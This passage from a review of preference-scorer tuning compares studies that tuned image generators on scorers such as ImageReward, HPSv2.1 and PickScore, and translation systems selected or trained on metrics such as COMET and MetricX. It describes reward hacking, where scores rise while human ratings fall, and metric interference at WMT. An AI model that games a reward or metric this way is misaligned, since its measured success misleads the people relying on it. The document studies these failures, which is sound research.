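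The oldest of the five studies is by Xu and colleagues, whose annotators ranked images that three different scorers had helped to select or tune. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward at Pinterest, using 1.5 million prompts. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger open generator, on HPSv2.1. (The inpainting study in earlier sections is by a different Shen.) *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained directly on Pick-a-Pic's human labels. The newest study, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), comes from Arena, a company that ranks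 models by its users' votes in blind side-by-side comparisons.

| Study | Generator and tuning | Scorer gain | Human result | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, best of 64 by ImageReward | ImageReward +1.23 | Preferred to the original 73% of the time | Annotators | About 180 |
| Xu and colleagues | Same, best of 64 by PickScore | ImageReward +0.60 | 72% | Annotators | About 180 |
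| Xu and colleagues | Same, tuned on ImageReward | ImageReward +0.50 | 58% | Annotators | About 180 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2, tuned on ImageReward | ImageReward +0.68 | 80% | Five raters per pair | 400 pairs |
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on Pick-a-Pic labels | PickScore +0.99 (held out) | Preferred to the original and to all rivals | User-study participants | 100 prompts |
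| Shen and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev, tuned on HPSv2.1 with ReFL | HPSv2.1 +0.009 | Rated excellent overall: 5.3% before, 3.1% after | 10 trained annotators, 3 experts | 500 prompts, five raters each |
| Shen and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev, tuned on HPSv2.1 with SRPO | None | Rated excellent overall: 5.3% before, 29.4% after | Same | Same |
| Ban and colleagues | FLUX.2-dev, several rewards combined | Not reported | +69 Elo, or about 60% | Arena's users | Not reported |
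| Ban and colleagues | Ideogram 4, several rewards combined | Not reported | +20 Elo, or about 53% | Arena's users | Not reported |

The figure of 180 is an estimate from Xu and colleagues' published win counts, assuming annotators ranked all seven versions of each image together. In every study, the researchers who ran the human test were also proposing their own scorer or tuning method.

### Selecting the best of 64 images

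When ImageReward picked the best of 64 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the mean ImageReward score rose from 0.11 to 1.34, compared with 0.70 when PickScore did the picking. Annotators preferred ImageReward's picks to the generator's ordinary output 73.3 percent of the time, and PickScore's picks 72.2 percent. The margin of error on each percentage is six or seven points, so these results don't show that either scorer picked better images. A second set of harder prompts gave 74.4 and 72.7 percent, and the mean ImageReward score again rose about twice as much when ImageReward did the picking.

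The Bradley-Terry formula converts each ImageReward gain into a predicted win rate. The table compares these predictions with the annotators' choices, both for selection and for tuning with ReFL, which follows the scorer's gradient.

| Scorer used | Method | ImageReward gain | Predicted win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Best of 64 | 0.52 | 63% | 67% |
| PickScore | Best of 64 | 0.60 | 65% | 72% |
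| ImageReward | Best of 64 | 1.23 | 77% | 73% |
| HPS | ReFL | 0.37 | 59% | 53% |
| PickScore | ReFL | 0.36 | 59% | 57% |
| ImageReward | ReFL | 0.50 | 62% | 58% |

ImageReward's gain predicted too high a win rate when ImageReward itself selected the images, and too low a win rate when it was held out and HPS or PickScore selected them. The prediction is rough because it treats the average gap as the gap in every pair, and some of these differences are within the margin of error. But the Gaussian model leads us to expect this pattern when a scorer grades images that its own errors helped to select.

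Selecting images with HPS and tuning a model with ReFL on ImageReward raised the ImageReward score by nearly the same amount, but annotators preferred the selected images 67 percent of the time and the tuned model's images only 58 percent. This may be because the tuned model was trained on ImageReward, the same scorer used to measure the gain. It could also be because selected images are still ordinary outputs of the original generator, whereas tuning can introduce faults that the original never produced. The ReFL models trained on HPS and PickScore also fell short of the prediction, which is weak evidence for the second explanation because there are so few comparisons.

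In a larger test, the model tuned with ReFL on ImageReward won 58.8 percent of roughly 380 untied comparisons, so the gain from tuning is probably real but modest.

The annotators and ImageReward were not entirely independent. In their guide for labelling ImageReward's training data, Xu and colleagues told labellers to put realism and harmlessness ahead of a close match to the prompt in most cases. The human tests of the tuned models used the same form of ranking. If ImageReward's picks were very slightly better, a shared definition of quality could explain this.

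### Training for longer

Xu and colleagues also tested RAFT. In each round of this method, the current generator makes ten images for each of 10,000 prompts, ImageReward selects 10,000 of them, and the generator trains on the selection. After one round, annotators preferred the tuned model to the original 49.9 percent of the time. This fell to 30.9 percent after two rounds and 21.0 percent after three. Images that ImageReward picked from the original generator's output had won 73 percent of comparisons.

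Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to over-fitting. ImageReward's errors may not be the only cause, because a generator trained repeatedly on its own images can lose quality whichever scorer selects them. Either way, a scorer that is good at choosing among existing images may be a poor guide for many rounds of training.

Zhang and colleagues compared RAFT and ReFL with three other ways of tuning Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward. They trained with each method until the score levelled off, except for RAFT, which diverged. The untuned model's ImageReward score on the main prompt set was 0.17.

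| Tuning method | ImageReward | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 1.29 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning | 0.85 | 1 |
| DRaFT (gradients through the sampler) | 0.82 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.44 | 2 |
| RAFT | 0.34 | 5 |

The two orderings have a rank correlation of 0.30, which for five models is close to no relationship. ReFL had by far the highest score and came fourth. Reward-weighted training came second with less than a quarter of ReFL's gain. It trains only on images from the original generator and gives the high-scoring ones more weight, so it can't follow the scorer far from familiar images. (In Xu and colleagues' earlier test, the same approach lost to the original generator, winning 39.5 percent. The prompts, generator and scale of training all differed.)

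Human raters compared Zhang and colleagues' model with each rival, so the ranks of the four rivals are probably indirect. The result against the original generator is more secure. On 400 prompts with five raters each, people preferred the tuned model's images 80.3 percent of the time, while its ImageReward gain of 0.68 would predict only 66 percent. Even though the model was graded with the scorer used to train it, the score understated how often people would prefer its images. This may be because ImageReward was trained on noisy labels. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another on only 65 percent of pairs, and a scorer trained on such labels learns to predict preferences closer to an even split. The Pinterest raters may have been more consistent, or the differences easier to see.

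Zhang and colleagues suggest that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the scorer's gradient, while reinforcement learning uses only its output. Their ranking only partly fits this explanation, because RAFT came last even though it uses no gradient. Shen and colleagues' results are also evidence against this explanation.

### Scorer tuning on FLUX.1-dev

Shen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 in five ways. Ten trained annotators and three experts then rated images for 500 prompts, with five annotators on each prompt. They graded each image excellent, good, pass or fail on several qualities. The table gives the percentage rated excellent.

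| Model | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

The four methods that simply optimized for HPSv2.1 all raised the score but lowered the share of images rated excellent overall. Three also fell below the untuned model on realism, while DRaFT-LV matched it. DanceGRPO, which used reinforcement learning without a gradient from the scorer, had the lowest realism of all. The largest gain in HPSv2.1 was only 0.009, while the PickScore training in the opening case raised it by 0.039 on a weaker generator.

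The strength of the evidence for these losses depends on whether the ratings are independent. If all 2,500 ratings per model are independent, ReFL's fall in realism from 8.2 to 5.5 percent is very unlikely to be chance. If the five ratings of each image mostly repeat one another, there are effectively only 500, and the fall could be chance. All four models fell overall, which makes a real loss more likely.

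SRPO, the paper's proposed method, produced the largest gain in human ratings in any of these studies, but its mean score on HPSv2.1, the scorer used to train it, stayed at 0.289. ImageReward barely moved, from 1.115 to 1.118. PickScore rose from 22.67 to 23.04, but Direct-Align reached 23.03 even though raters liked it less than the untuned model.

The unchanged score follows from how SRPO works. HPSv2.1 multiplies a vector for the image, $f(x)$, by a vector for the text. SRPO scores each image twice, once with a phrase for a wanted quality (such as realism) in front of the prompt and once with a phrase for an unwanted one. It trains on the difference:

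$$r(x) = f(x)^\top (C_1 - C_2),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two text vectors. Suppose a reddish image scores 0.31 with the realistic phrase and 0.30 with the other, while a more natural image scores 0.29 and 0.27. Plain HPSv2.1 favours the reddish image. The difference favours the natural one, by 0.02 to 0.01, because whatever bonus the scorer gives to red tones regardless of the text has cancelled out. Any general quality that the scorer rewards regardless of the text cancels as well, so the ordinary HPSv2.1 score has no particular reason to rise.

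SRPO also trains on a wider range of noise levels than ReFL or DRaFT. In a separate test with PickScore, Shen and colleagues trained one model on only the last quarter of the noise levels, where the generator settles texture and other fine detail. Annotators picked out its images as over-processed much more often than those of a model trained on the first quarter. But Direct-Align also uses the wider range, without the subtraction, and its realism still fell, so the subtraction probably accounts for most of SRPO's gain.

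The 38.9 percent figure needs careful interpretation because SRPO trained for realism. Three quarters of the prompts came from outside the benchmark's photo category, and the main human results cover realism, aesthetics and overall preference but omit the annotators' ratings of how well images matched the text. A model that made every picture more photographic might score well on realism and still disappoint someone who wanted a watercolour. The rise in overall ratings suggests that this was not a large problem for these raters. Ban and colleagues, however, count drift towards photorealism as a form of reward hacking.

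### Arena's combined reward

Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, with several existing recipes. Two vision-language judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, compared each tuned model with the original on 1,000 prompts from Arena's users. The win rates below have margins of error of about 2.5 points.

| Training reward | Gemini judge | GPT-5.4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT's recipe | 29.0% | 39.6% |
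| PickScore alone | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Arena's own scorer alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist of requested content alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Combined reward with PickScore | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Combined reward with Arena's scorer | 66.0% | 57.2% |

DiffusionNFT's recipe trains on PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore throughout and adds tests of object composition and text in some stages. Ban and colleagues ran it as a baseline on their own prompts, and its developers might have got better results. Still, the model lost 60 to 70 percent of comparisons with its own starting point, which is a bad outcome for training on a mixture of five rewards.

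Models trained on a single preference scorer came out near or below parity. Arena's scorer is recent and uses a 27-billion-parameter model and about 5 million votes on more than 100 generators, collected up to June 2026. During training, scores from both Arena's scorer and PickScore kept rising, while judged quality soon levelled off and then fell. The Gemini judge already rated the PickScore-trained model below parity at the first checkpoint tested, so stopping at a later one would not have helped.

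The combined reward adds two checklists to the preference scorer. A Gemini model breaks each training prompt into an average of 18 yes-or-no questions about what the image should contain, and a Qwen vision-language model answers them for each image. The share of yes answers is the faithfulness reward. The second checklist penalises content not in the prompt, but applies only to the roughly 31 percent of prompts that leave little room for invention. The programme standardises each reward over a batch of images and adds the rewards with equal weight.

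Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the resulting model. Two faults recurred: garbled text that the prompt hadn't requested, and photographic images where the prompt had named another style, such as a storybook illustration. For a second training run, they added detectors for both. If $z$ is an image's standardised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

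$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0).$$

An image with a score of 1.5 and garbled text therefore drops to 0, while one with a score of −0.5 stays at −0.5. An image gets no bonus for avoiding a fault, so the generator gains little by learning to fool the detector. When Ban and colleagues instead rewarded the generator for passing the detectors, the Gemini win rate fell from 63.5 to 52.6 percent. The final model averages the weights of the two runs.

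All of these win rates come from automatic judges. Arena's users voted only on models trained with the combined reward, so no human votes directly support the finding that PickScore or DiffusionNFT's recipe fails on FLUX.2-dev. The finding is still plausible, and it fits Shen and colleagues' human ratings of the earlier FLUX.

### What Arena's voters thought

The untuned FLUX.2-dev had an Arena rating of 1132.8, and the final tuned model reached 1202.1. On the Elo scale, a gap of $\Delta$ points corresponds to a win rate of

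$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

The 69-point rating gap between the two versions of FLUX.2-dev corresponds to a predicted win rate of 59.8 percent. If the published margins of 14 and 13 points are independent 95 percent intervals, the predicted rate lies between about 57 and 62 percent. The rate is calculated from the ratings because voters compared each version with Arena's whole pool of models, not only with the other version.

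The paper does not name the preference scorer behind the deployed FLUX.2-dev model. It was probably Arena's own scorer, because the appendix labels sample images from the first training run "champion (as served)" and uses "champ" for one half of the averaged model built on Arena's scorer. If so, the Gemini judge's 66 percent was about six points too high and GPT-5.4's 57 percent was about three points too low. If the deployed model used PickScore, both judges' figures were two or three points too high.

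Some of the Gemini judge's excess may come from the choice of checkpoint. Ban and colleagues tested five checkpoints per run on the same 1,000 prompts and reported the best. Even if all five were equally good, reporting the highest score would add about 1.4 points on average. On 791 public prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint, the Gemini win rate was 60.1 percent, close to the figure from live votes, though Ban and colleagues suspect that those prompts are simpler. Gemini models also wrote the training checklists, which could have made the judge's standards resemble the reward, but the PickScore version used the same checklists and both judges gave it almost the same win rate, which weakens that explanation.

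If Arena's scorer trained the deployed model, then Arena's users wrote the training prompts, supplied the preference data and judged the result. The model could have won the final votes by matching those users' particular tastes, though not by exploiting faults in the scorer's network, because the votes were new and blind. This hardly matters for a company that serves those users, but a different audience might have seen a smaller improvement.

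Ideogram 4, which led the open models on Arena's leaderboard, improved much less. Its rating rose from 1204 to 1223.5, which corresponds to a win rate of 52.8 percent. On the same assumptions about the margins, the gain is between 6 and 33 points, so it could be almost nothing. The Gemini judge had put the win rate at 55.3 percent and GPT-5.4 had put it at 62.3 percent. GPT-5.4's estimate was clearly further from the human result here, although it was probably the closer of the two for FLUX.2-dev.

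### Why some gains survive

A weak starting model leaves more room for real improvement. Simple tuning on ImageReward won 58 percent of human comparisons with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 80 percent with Stable Diffusion 2, while four attempts to raise HPSv2.1 scores on FLUX.1-dev all did worse overall with human raters. The scorers, raters and questions differed between these studies, so the comparison is loose. Ban and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they trained two generators on the same scorers, one at a time.

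| Preference scorer | FLUX.2-dev, Gemini | FLUX.2-dev, GPT-5.4 | Ideogram 4, Gemini | Ideogram 4, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% | 33.4% | 40.3% |
| Arena's scorer | 50.7% | 41.7% | 26.6% | 28.5% |

All four win rates are lower for the stronger generator, even though its training included an extra reward for rendering text. Two generators with different architectures and one run of each can't establish a rule. The stronger generator's rates are more likely lower because it has fewer faults to fix, as the Janus-Pro results suggested, than because old scorers have never seen images this good. That second explanation may hold for PickScore, but Arena's scorer learned from current models and did even worse on Ideogram 4.

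The amount of optimisation also matters. RAFT's win rate fell from parity to 21 percent in three rounds. ReFL beat the original generator when Xu and colleagues trained it for one pass and raised ImageReward by 0.50, but it came near the bottom of Zhang and colleagues' ranking when ImageReward rose by 1.12. How far a generator can be trained before it gets worse depends on what else is in the reward. Training on PickScore alone left FLUX.2-dev at or below parity, but training on PickScore with the checklists and detectors gave it a win rate above 62 percent with both judges. A flawed scorer can still be useful if another part of the reward penalises the easiest ways of raising its score.

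More preference data also helped, but slowly. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev against versions of Arena's scorer that were trained on different numbers of votes. With the checklists, the Gemini win rate was 53.7 percent for 10,000 votes, 60.7 for 100,000, 61.1 for 500,000 and 64.2 for the full set of about 5.6 million. Going from 100,000 votes to the full set, a 56-fold increase, added 3.5 points.

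Results also depend on what raters are asked to judge. When Ban and colleagues trained on Arena's scorer alone, the tuned model remained competitive on aesthetics, but its faithfulness to the prompt fell below parity and kept falling. Asking raters only which picture looked nicer would have missed this decline. Li and colleagues asked three questions about each comparison: which image people preferred overall, which looked better regardless of the prompt, and which matched the text. On all three, raters favored their model over the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and over rivals that included Diffusion-DPO.

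PickScore shares its training labels with the winning model, as it does with Diffusion-DPO, but here its scores matched those human raters' choice. The winning model had the highest mean PickScore on each of three prompt sets, while its mean HPSv2 score was clearly the highest on only one.

A drop in a held-out scorer's rating can also reflect a real loss of quality. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, a version of DPO trained on pairs labelled for correct text raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70, but its score on the held-out HPSv3 fell from 8.68 to 6.83. The paper's own method raised both, and human raters in a 30-prompt test generally preferred its visual quality to that of the other tuned models.

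Side-by-side comparisons can miss a loss of diversity, as scorers do, because the rater sees only one image from each model. A rater comparing two portraits of a dentist, for example, can't tell that nearly all the tuned model's dentists look alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how evenly their generators' portraits were spread over four skin-tone categories, with zero meaning a perfectly even spread. Tuning on ImageReward worsened the figure from 0.567 to 0.659. When they added rewards for varied skin tones and for including the requested objects, the figure improved to 0.499, and the model kept most of its ImageReward gain.

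## Machine translation systems tuned on quality metrics

Translation is a stricter test than image generation because a bilingual rater can compare the output with a source text and mark the wrong words, whereas people can disagree about which of two pictures they like. Translation developers also use learned quality metrics to filter training data, tune systems and choose among finished translations. Most human studies of tuned image models come from the people who tuned them, but the organisers of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collect human grades each year for systems from competing teams, many of which have used such metrics.

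The learned metrics are preference scorers because their developers trained them on human ratings of translations. The main families are COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, and MetricX and BLEURT, both from Google. Most of these metrics compare a translation with a human reference. Quality-estimation metrics, such as CometKiwi and MetricX-QE, need only the source text and the translation. Two older metrics, BLEU and chrF, involve no learning. BLEU counts the words and phrases a translation shares with the reference, and chrF counts shared character strings.

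### Choosing one translation from many

In greedy decoding, a translation model outputs the most probable next piece of text at every step. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead samples many candidate translations and picks the one that is most like the rest. With $C$ as the set of candidates and $M(y, y')$ as the metric's score for $y$ when $y'$ serves as the reference, the choice is

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y' \in C} M(y, y').$$

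Suppose the candidates are "The shop is closed", "The shop is shut" and "The ship is closed". The metric gives the first two a similarity of 0.9, the first and third 0.6, and the second and third 0.5. The first candidate's average similarity to the other two is 0.75, the second's is 0.70 and the third's is 0.55, so MBR picks the first. "Ship" is rejected only because the other candidates don't contain it, so a mistake that most of the candidates shared would be selected. A quality-estimation metric doesn't need this comparison, so selection is ordinary best-of-n.

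Raters often grade the translations with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They mark each error and classify it by type and as minor or major. The score is a weighted sum of the errors, typically one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so lower is better.

### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for tuning and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones. The interference is direct if the metric is used to choose among outputs at test time, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect if the metric influenced the model's weights through tuning or the choice of training data. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort evaluation more, and their experiments supported this.

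For the indirect case, they trained four versions of Gemma-2B, a small language model, each on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. One version used random examples, and the other three used the examples scored highest by CometKiwi, MetricX-QE and XCOMET-QE (a later member of the COMET family), respectively. On English–Chinese translation, each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, so the scores can't show which metric made the best filter. But the gains over random selection also appeared on most other metrics. CometKiwi's selection raised chrF from 24.36 to 26.57 and BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16, so filtering probably did improve the translations.

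For the direct case, they sampled 20 candidate translations per source text from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised for translation, and used one metric at a time for MBR decoding. The table gives some of the results for English–Chinese, where the effects were strongest.

| Selection | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
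| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |

Choosing translations by COMET score raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. According to an earlier study of how metric gains relate to human judgements, a COMET gain of more than one point would mean that people prefer the system more than 90 percent of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high when COMET has selected the translations. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good paraphrase shares less text with the reference than a literal translation.

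One way to isolate the distortion is to compare how selection by COMET and a larger model each change the scores of individual translations. Replacing Tower-v2-7B with the 70-billion-parameter version, both with greedy decoding, moved COMET and chrF in the same direction for more than 70 percent of the translations. Keeping the small model and selecting by COMET moved the two metrics in opposite directions for about a third, mostly with COMET rising and chrF falling. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

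Selecting by BLEURT distorted the relation between COMET and chrF in a similar but weaker way, even though COMET had no part in the selection. BLEURT and COMET scores correlate at 0.75 on individual translations. Mean COMET fell from 87.22 to 87.06 under BLEURT selection, less than the large drop in chrF would normally suggest. A developer who used COMET as the held-out metric would have underestimated any damage.

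The distortion also appears when COMET scores are compared with human scores. Using the English–Chinese ratings from WMT24, Pombal and colleagues compared Tower-v2-70B, which used COMET selection, and GPT-4, which raters had placed first for that language pair, with four other systems that had not used COMET. For the same difference in human score, Tower's COMET advantage over those systems tended to be larger than GPT-4's. Tower and GPT-4 differ in more than their use of COMET, so this comparison isolates its effect less well than the one between two versions of Tower.

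### Human ratings of selected translations

In a larger experiment, described in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) directly tested whether people like the translations that metrics select. They sampled 128 translations of each source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, selected among them with 12 reference-based metrics and five quality-estimation metrics, then graded the selections with the other metrics. Deutsch and Freitag helped develop MetricX, and two of Pombal's co-authors helped develop COMET, so both critiques come partly from the metrics' developers.

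The table shows averages over 14 language pairs. The suffix XXL marks the largest version of a metric.

| Selected by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
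| CometKiwi-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 55.3 |

This table compares results by which metric selected the translations and which metric graded them, and the results look encouraging. The two metrics, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, come from different developers. Selecting by MetricX raised XCOMET-XXL scores by 3.2 points, which is 42 percent of the gain from selecting by XCOMET-XXL itself. Selecting by XCOMET-XXL produced 36 percent of the possible gain on MetricX.

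Kovacs and colleagues then collected MQM ratings for 400 source segments in each of six language pairs: English to German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese to English. The same rater graded every version of a given segment, so differences in strictness between raters did not affect the comparison. Selecting translations with a single neural metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. In at least four cases it was significantly worse, including MetricX on Chinese–English and MetricX-QE on English–Malayalam. The study made about two dozen such comparisons, so chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one significantly worse result.

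In the image experiments, scores alone could not show whether transfer reflected real improvement. In the translation experiments, human raters found no general improvement even though transfer was 42 percent. The automatic averages cover more language pairs than the human ratings, but the same metric gains appeared within individual pairs.

COMET-22 and BLEURT scores fell slightly when MetricX or XCOMET-XXL was used for selection. Using COMET-22 as the held-out metric would therefore have led to roughly the same conclusion as the raters', while using XCOMET-XXL would have led to the wrong one, even though it is newer and other studies had found it more accurate.

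### Fluent but wrong

The ratings by error type suggest what went wrong. The table gives MQM error scores for Chinese–English user reviews, one of several kinds of text in the test.

| Selection | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| Ensemble | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.06 |

Selection by MetricX more than halved the fluency errors but nearly doubled the accuracy errors. In one Chinese source text, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller says it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a smooth English version in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave it 10 points for accuracy errors. Both metrics also scored this translation above the greedy one when given the real reference, while CometKiwi-XXL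 and COMET-22 scored it lower.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this happens because MBR decoding with a metric like MetricX compares candidates only with each other, not with the source. Fluent but invented content that appears in many candidates therefore has an advantage. This can't be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE uses the source and did no better.

Earlier studies found that people preferred translations from MBR decoding with a single metric to greedy translations. Kovacs and colleagues think that greedy translations have since become so fluent that there is little left to gain. In their study, raters scored Gemini's greedy translations better than professional reference translations in all six language pairs. The small gain they describe resembles the pattern in images, where tuning on a scorer helped weak generators more than strong ones. The study covers only one translation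 model, and only one person rated each translation, so it can't measure agreement between raters.

### Selecting with several metrics

An ensemble of metrics did beat greedy decoding. For each source text, every metric ranks the 128 candidates, and the system picks the one with the best average rank. This favours translations that no metric ranks badly. With two metrics, for example, a candidate ranked 1st and 90th averages 45.5, so it loses to one ranked 10th and 12th.

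The most successful ensemble combined the metrics whose licences allow commercial use. It included MetricX, COMET-22 and BLEURT as well as word- and character-overlap metrics such as chrF, but left out XCOMET and CometKiwi. Across all the rated segments, its translations had significantly fewer errors than those from greedy decoding, and it was the best system in every language pair except English–Hindi. On English–German news, however, its error score was worse than that of greedy decoding (2.16 versus 1.95).

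Averaging the scores of several metrics helps because the metrics make different mistakes. But a metric used to select translations can no longer grade them independently, so each metric added to the ensemble leaves one fewer for evaluation.

The metrics correlated weakly with human judgements of these translations. On Chinese–English, the rank correlation with the raters' scores was 0.28 for XCOMET-XXL, 0.34 for XCOMET-XL, and 0.35 for the average of those two and COMET-22. On English–German, the average reached only 0.13. This is partly because the raters saw translations that had already been selected using the metrics, which removed most of the obvious failures.

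### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

WMT's organisers can't afford to have people rate every system, so they first publish an automatic ranking. It is based on AutoRank, which combines several metrics into one score from 1 (best) to the number of systems (worst). Human ratings later replace the automatic ranking for the systems that raters assess.

AutoRank, the automatic ranking used at WMT24, was based on MetricX and CometKiwi. Unbabel-Tower70B received the best score, 1.0, in all 11 language pairs, often by a clear margin. On English–Icelandic, the runner-up scored 2.3. In *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) warned that systems built with COMET or MetricX would get "artificially higher scores". Pombal and colleagues report that Tower had used COMET for minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. AutoRank did not include COMET itself,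 but CometKiwi belongs to the same family. Human raters did not rank Tower first in every language pair.

For 2025, the organisers widened the panel to five metrics, adding XCOMET-XL and two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which grade translations using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) again warned of bias, noting that learned metrics correlate strongly with one another and that some teams had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward.

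Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, gained most from the automatic ranking, where it came first in 15 of 16 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human results. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. In the human ranking, Shy-hunyuan-MT shared first place in only two of the 15 pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean. The table shows Italian and some of the other pairs. The ranking counts the human reference translation as a competitor, and a range such as 5–6 means that the ratings can't separate the systems in those places.

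| Language pair | Automatic place | Human place | Human score | Best machine's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech–German | 1 | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English–Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

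Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training may explain the discrepancy. Its developers used reinforcement learning with two rewards, XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA run on DeepSeek V3. AutoRank used a smaller version of XCOMET and ran GEMBA on other models. All five metrics in the panel were therefore technically held out, but three were closely related to the rewards.

The system was still good. In the 13 language pairs that used the 100-point scale and where it had ranked first on automatic metrics, it trailed the best machine system by a median of 3.2 points. Among systems that met WMT's limits on size and openness, it was the best in 10 language pairs. Tuning on metrics seems to have produced a strong small model but also made it appear to be the best overall.

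In2x, which used MBR decoding, also fell, from second in the automatic ranking for English–Japanese to shared places 9–16 in the human ranking. On Japanese–Chinese it fell from second to 10–13. But Algharb, which also used MBR decoding and quality estimation, rose from fourth in the automatic ranking for English–Chinese to first in the human one. A system's use of a metric is therefore a reason to doubt a high automatic score, but it doesn't show that the score overstates the system's quality.

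The human rankings also have weaknesses. When annotators graded the same control passages, their scores had a correlation of 0.69 for Icelandic but only 0.28 for Japanese, so Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall in Icelandic is better established than its result in Japanese. An extra check of 40 English–Serbian documents showed that annotators had penalised some correct text merely for being in the Latin alphabet. Shy-hunyuan-MT was again near the top in that check.

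### When most of the panel misses the same error

The collapse in Egyptian Arabic had a different cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. The four systems with the best AutoRank all scored below 4 out of 100 with human raters, while GPT-4.1, with an AutoRank of 6.7, scored 77.0.

The panel got this wrong because averaging its five preliminary scores hid the warning in two of them. CometKiwi, MetricX and XCOMET all rated Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1, but the two language-model judges, whose prompt names the target language, ranked them the other way round. GPT-4.1 as a judge gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0 and its own translations 84.1. Self-preference is a possible explanation, though GPT-4.1 also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.5, and Command A, the other judge, also scored GPT-4.1 above Shy-hunyuan-MT.

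AutoRank also influenced which systems people rated. The organisers chose the eight best systems that met the size and openness limits, then filled the remaining places in AutoRank order. In Egyptian Arabic, raters scored nine of the 18 chosen machine systems below 4. Systems that were not chosen, such as Llama-4-Maverick, kept their AutoRank as their official result, so part of the final ranking depends on the metrics that the human ratings were meant to check.

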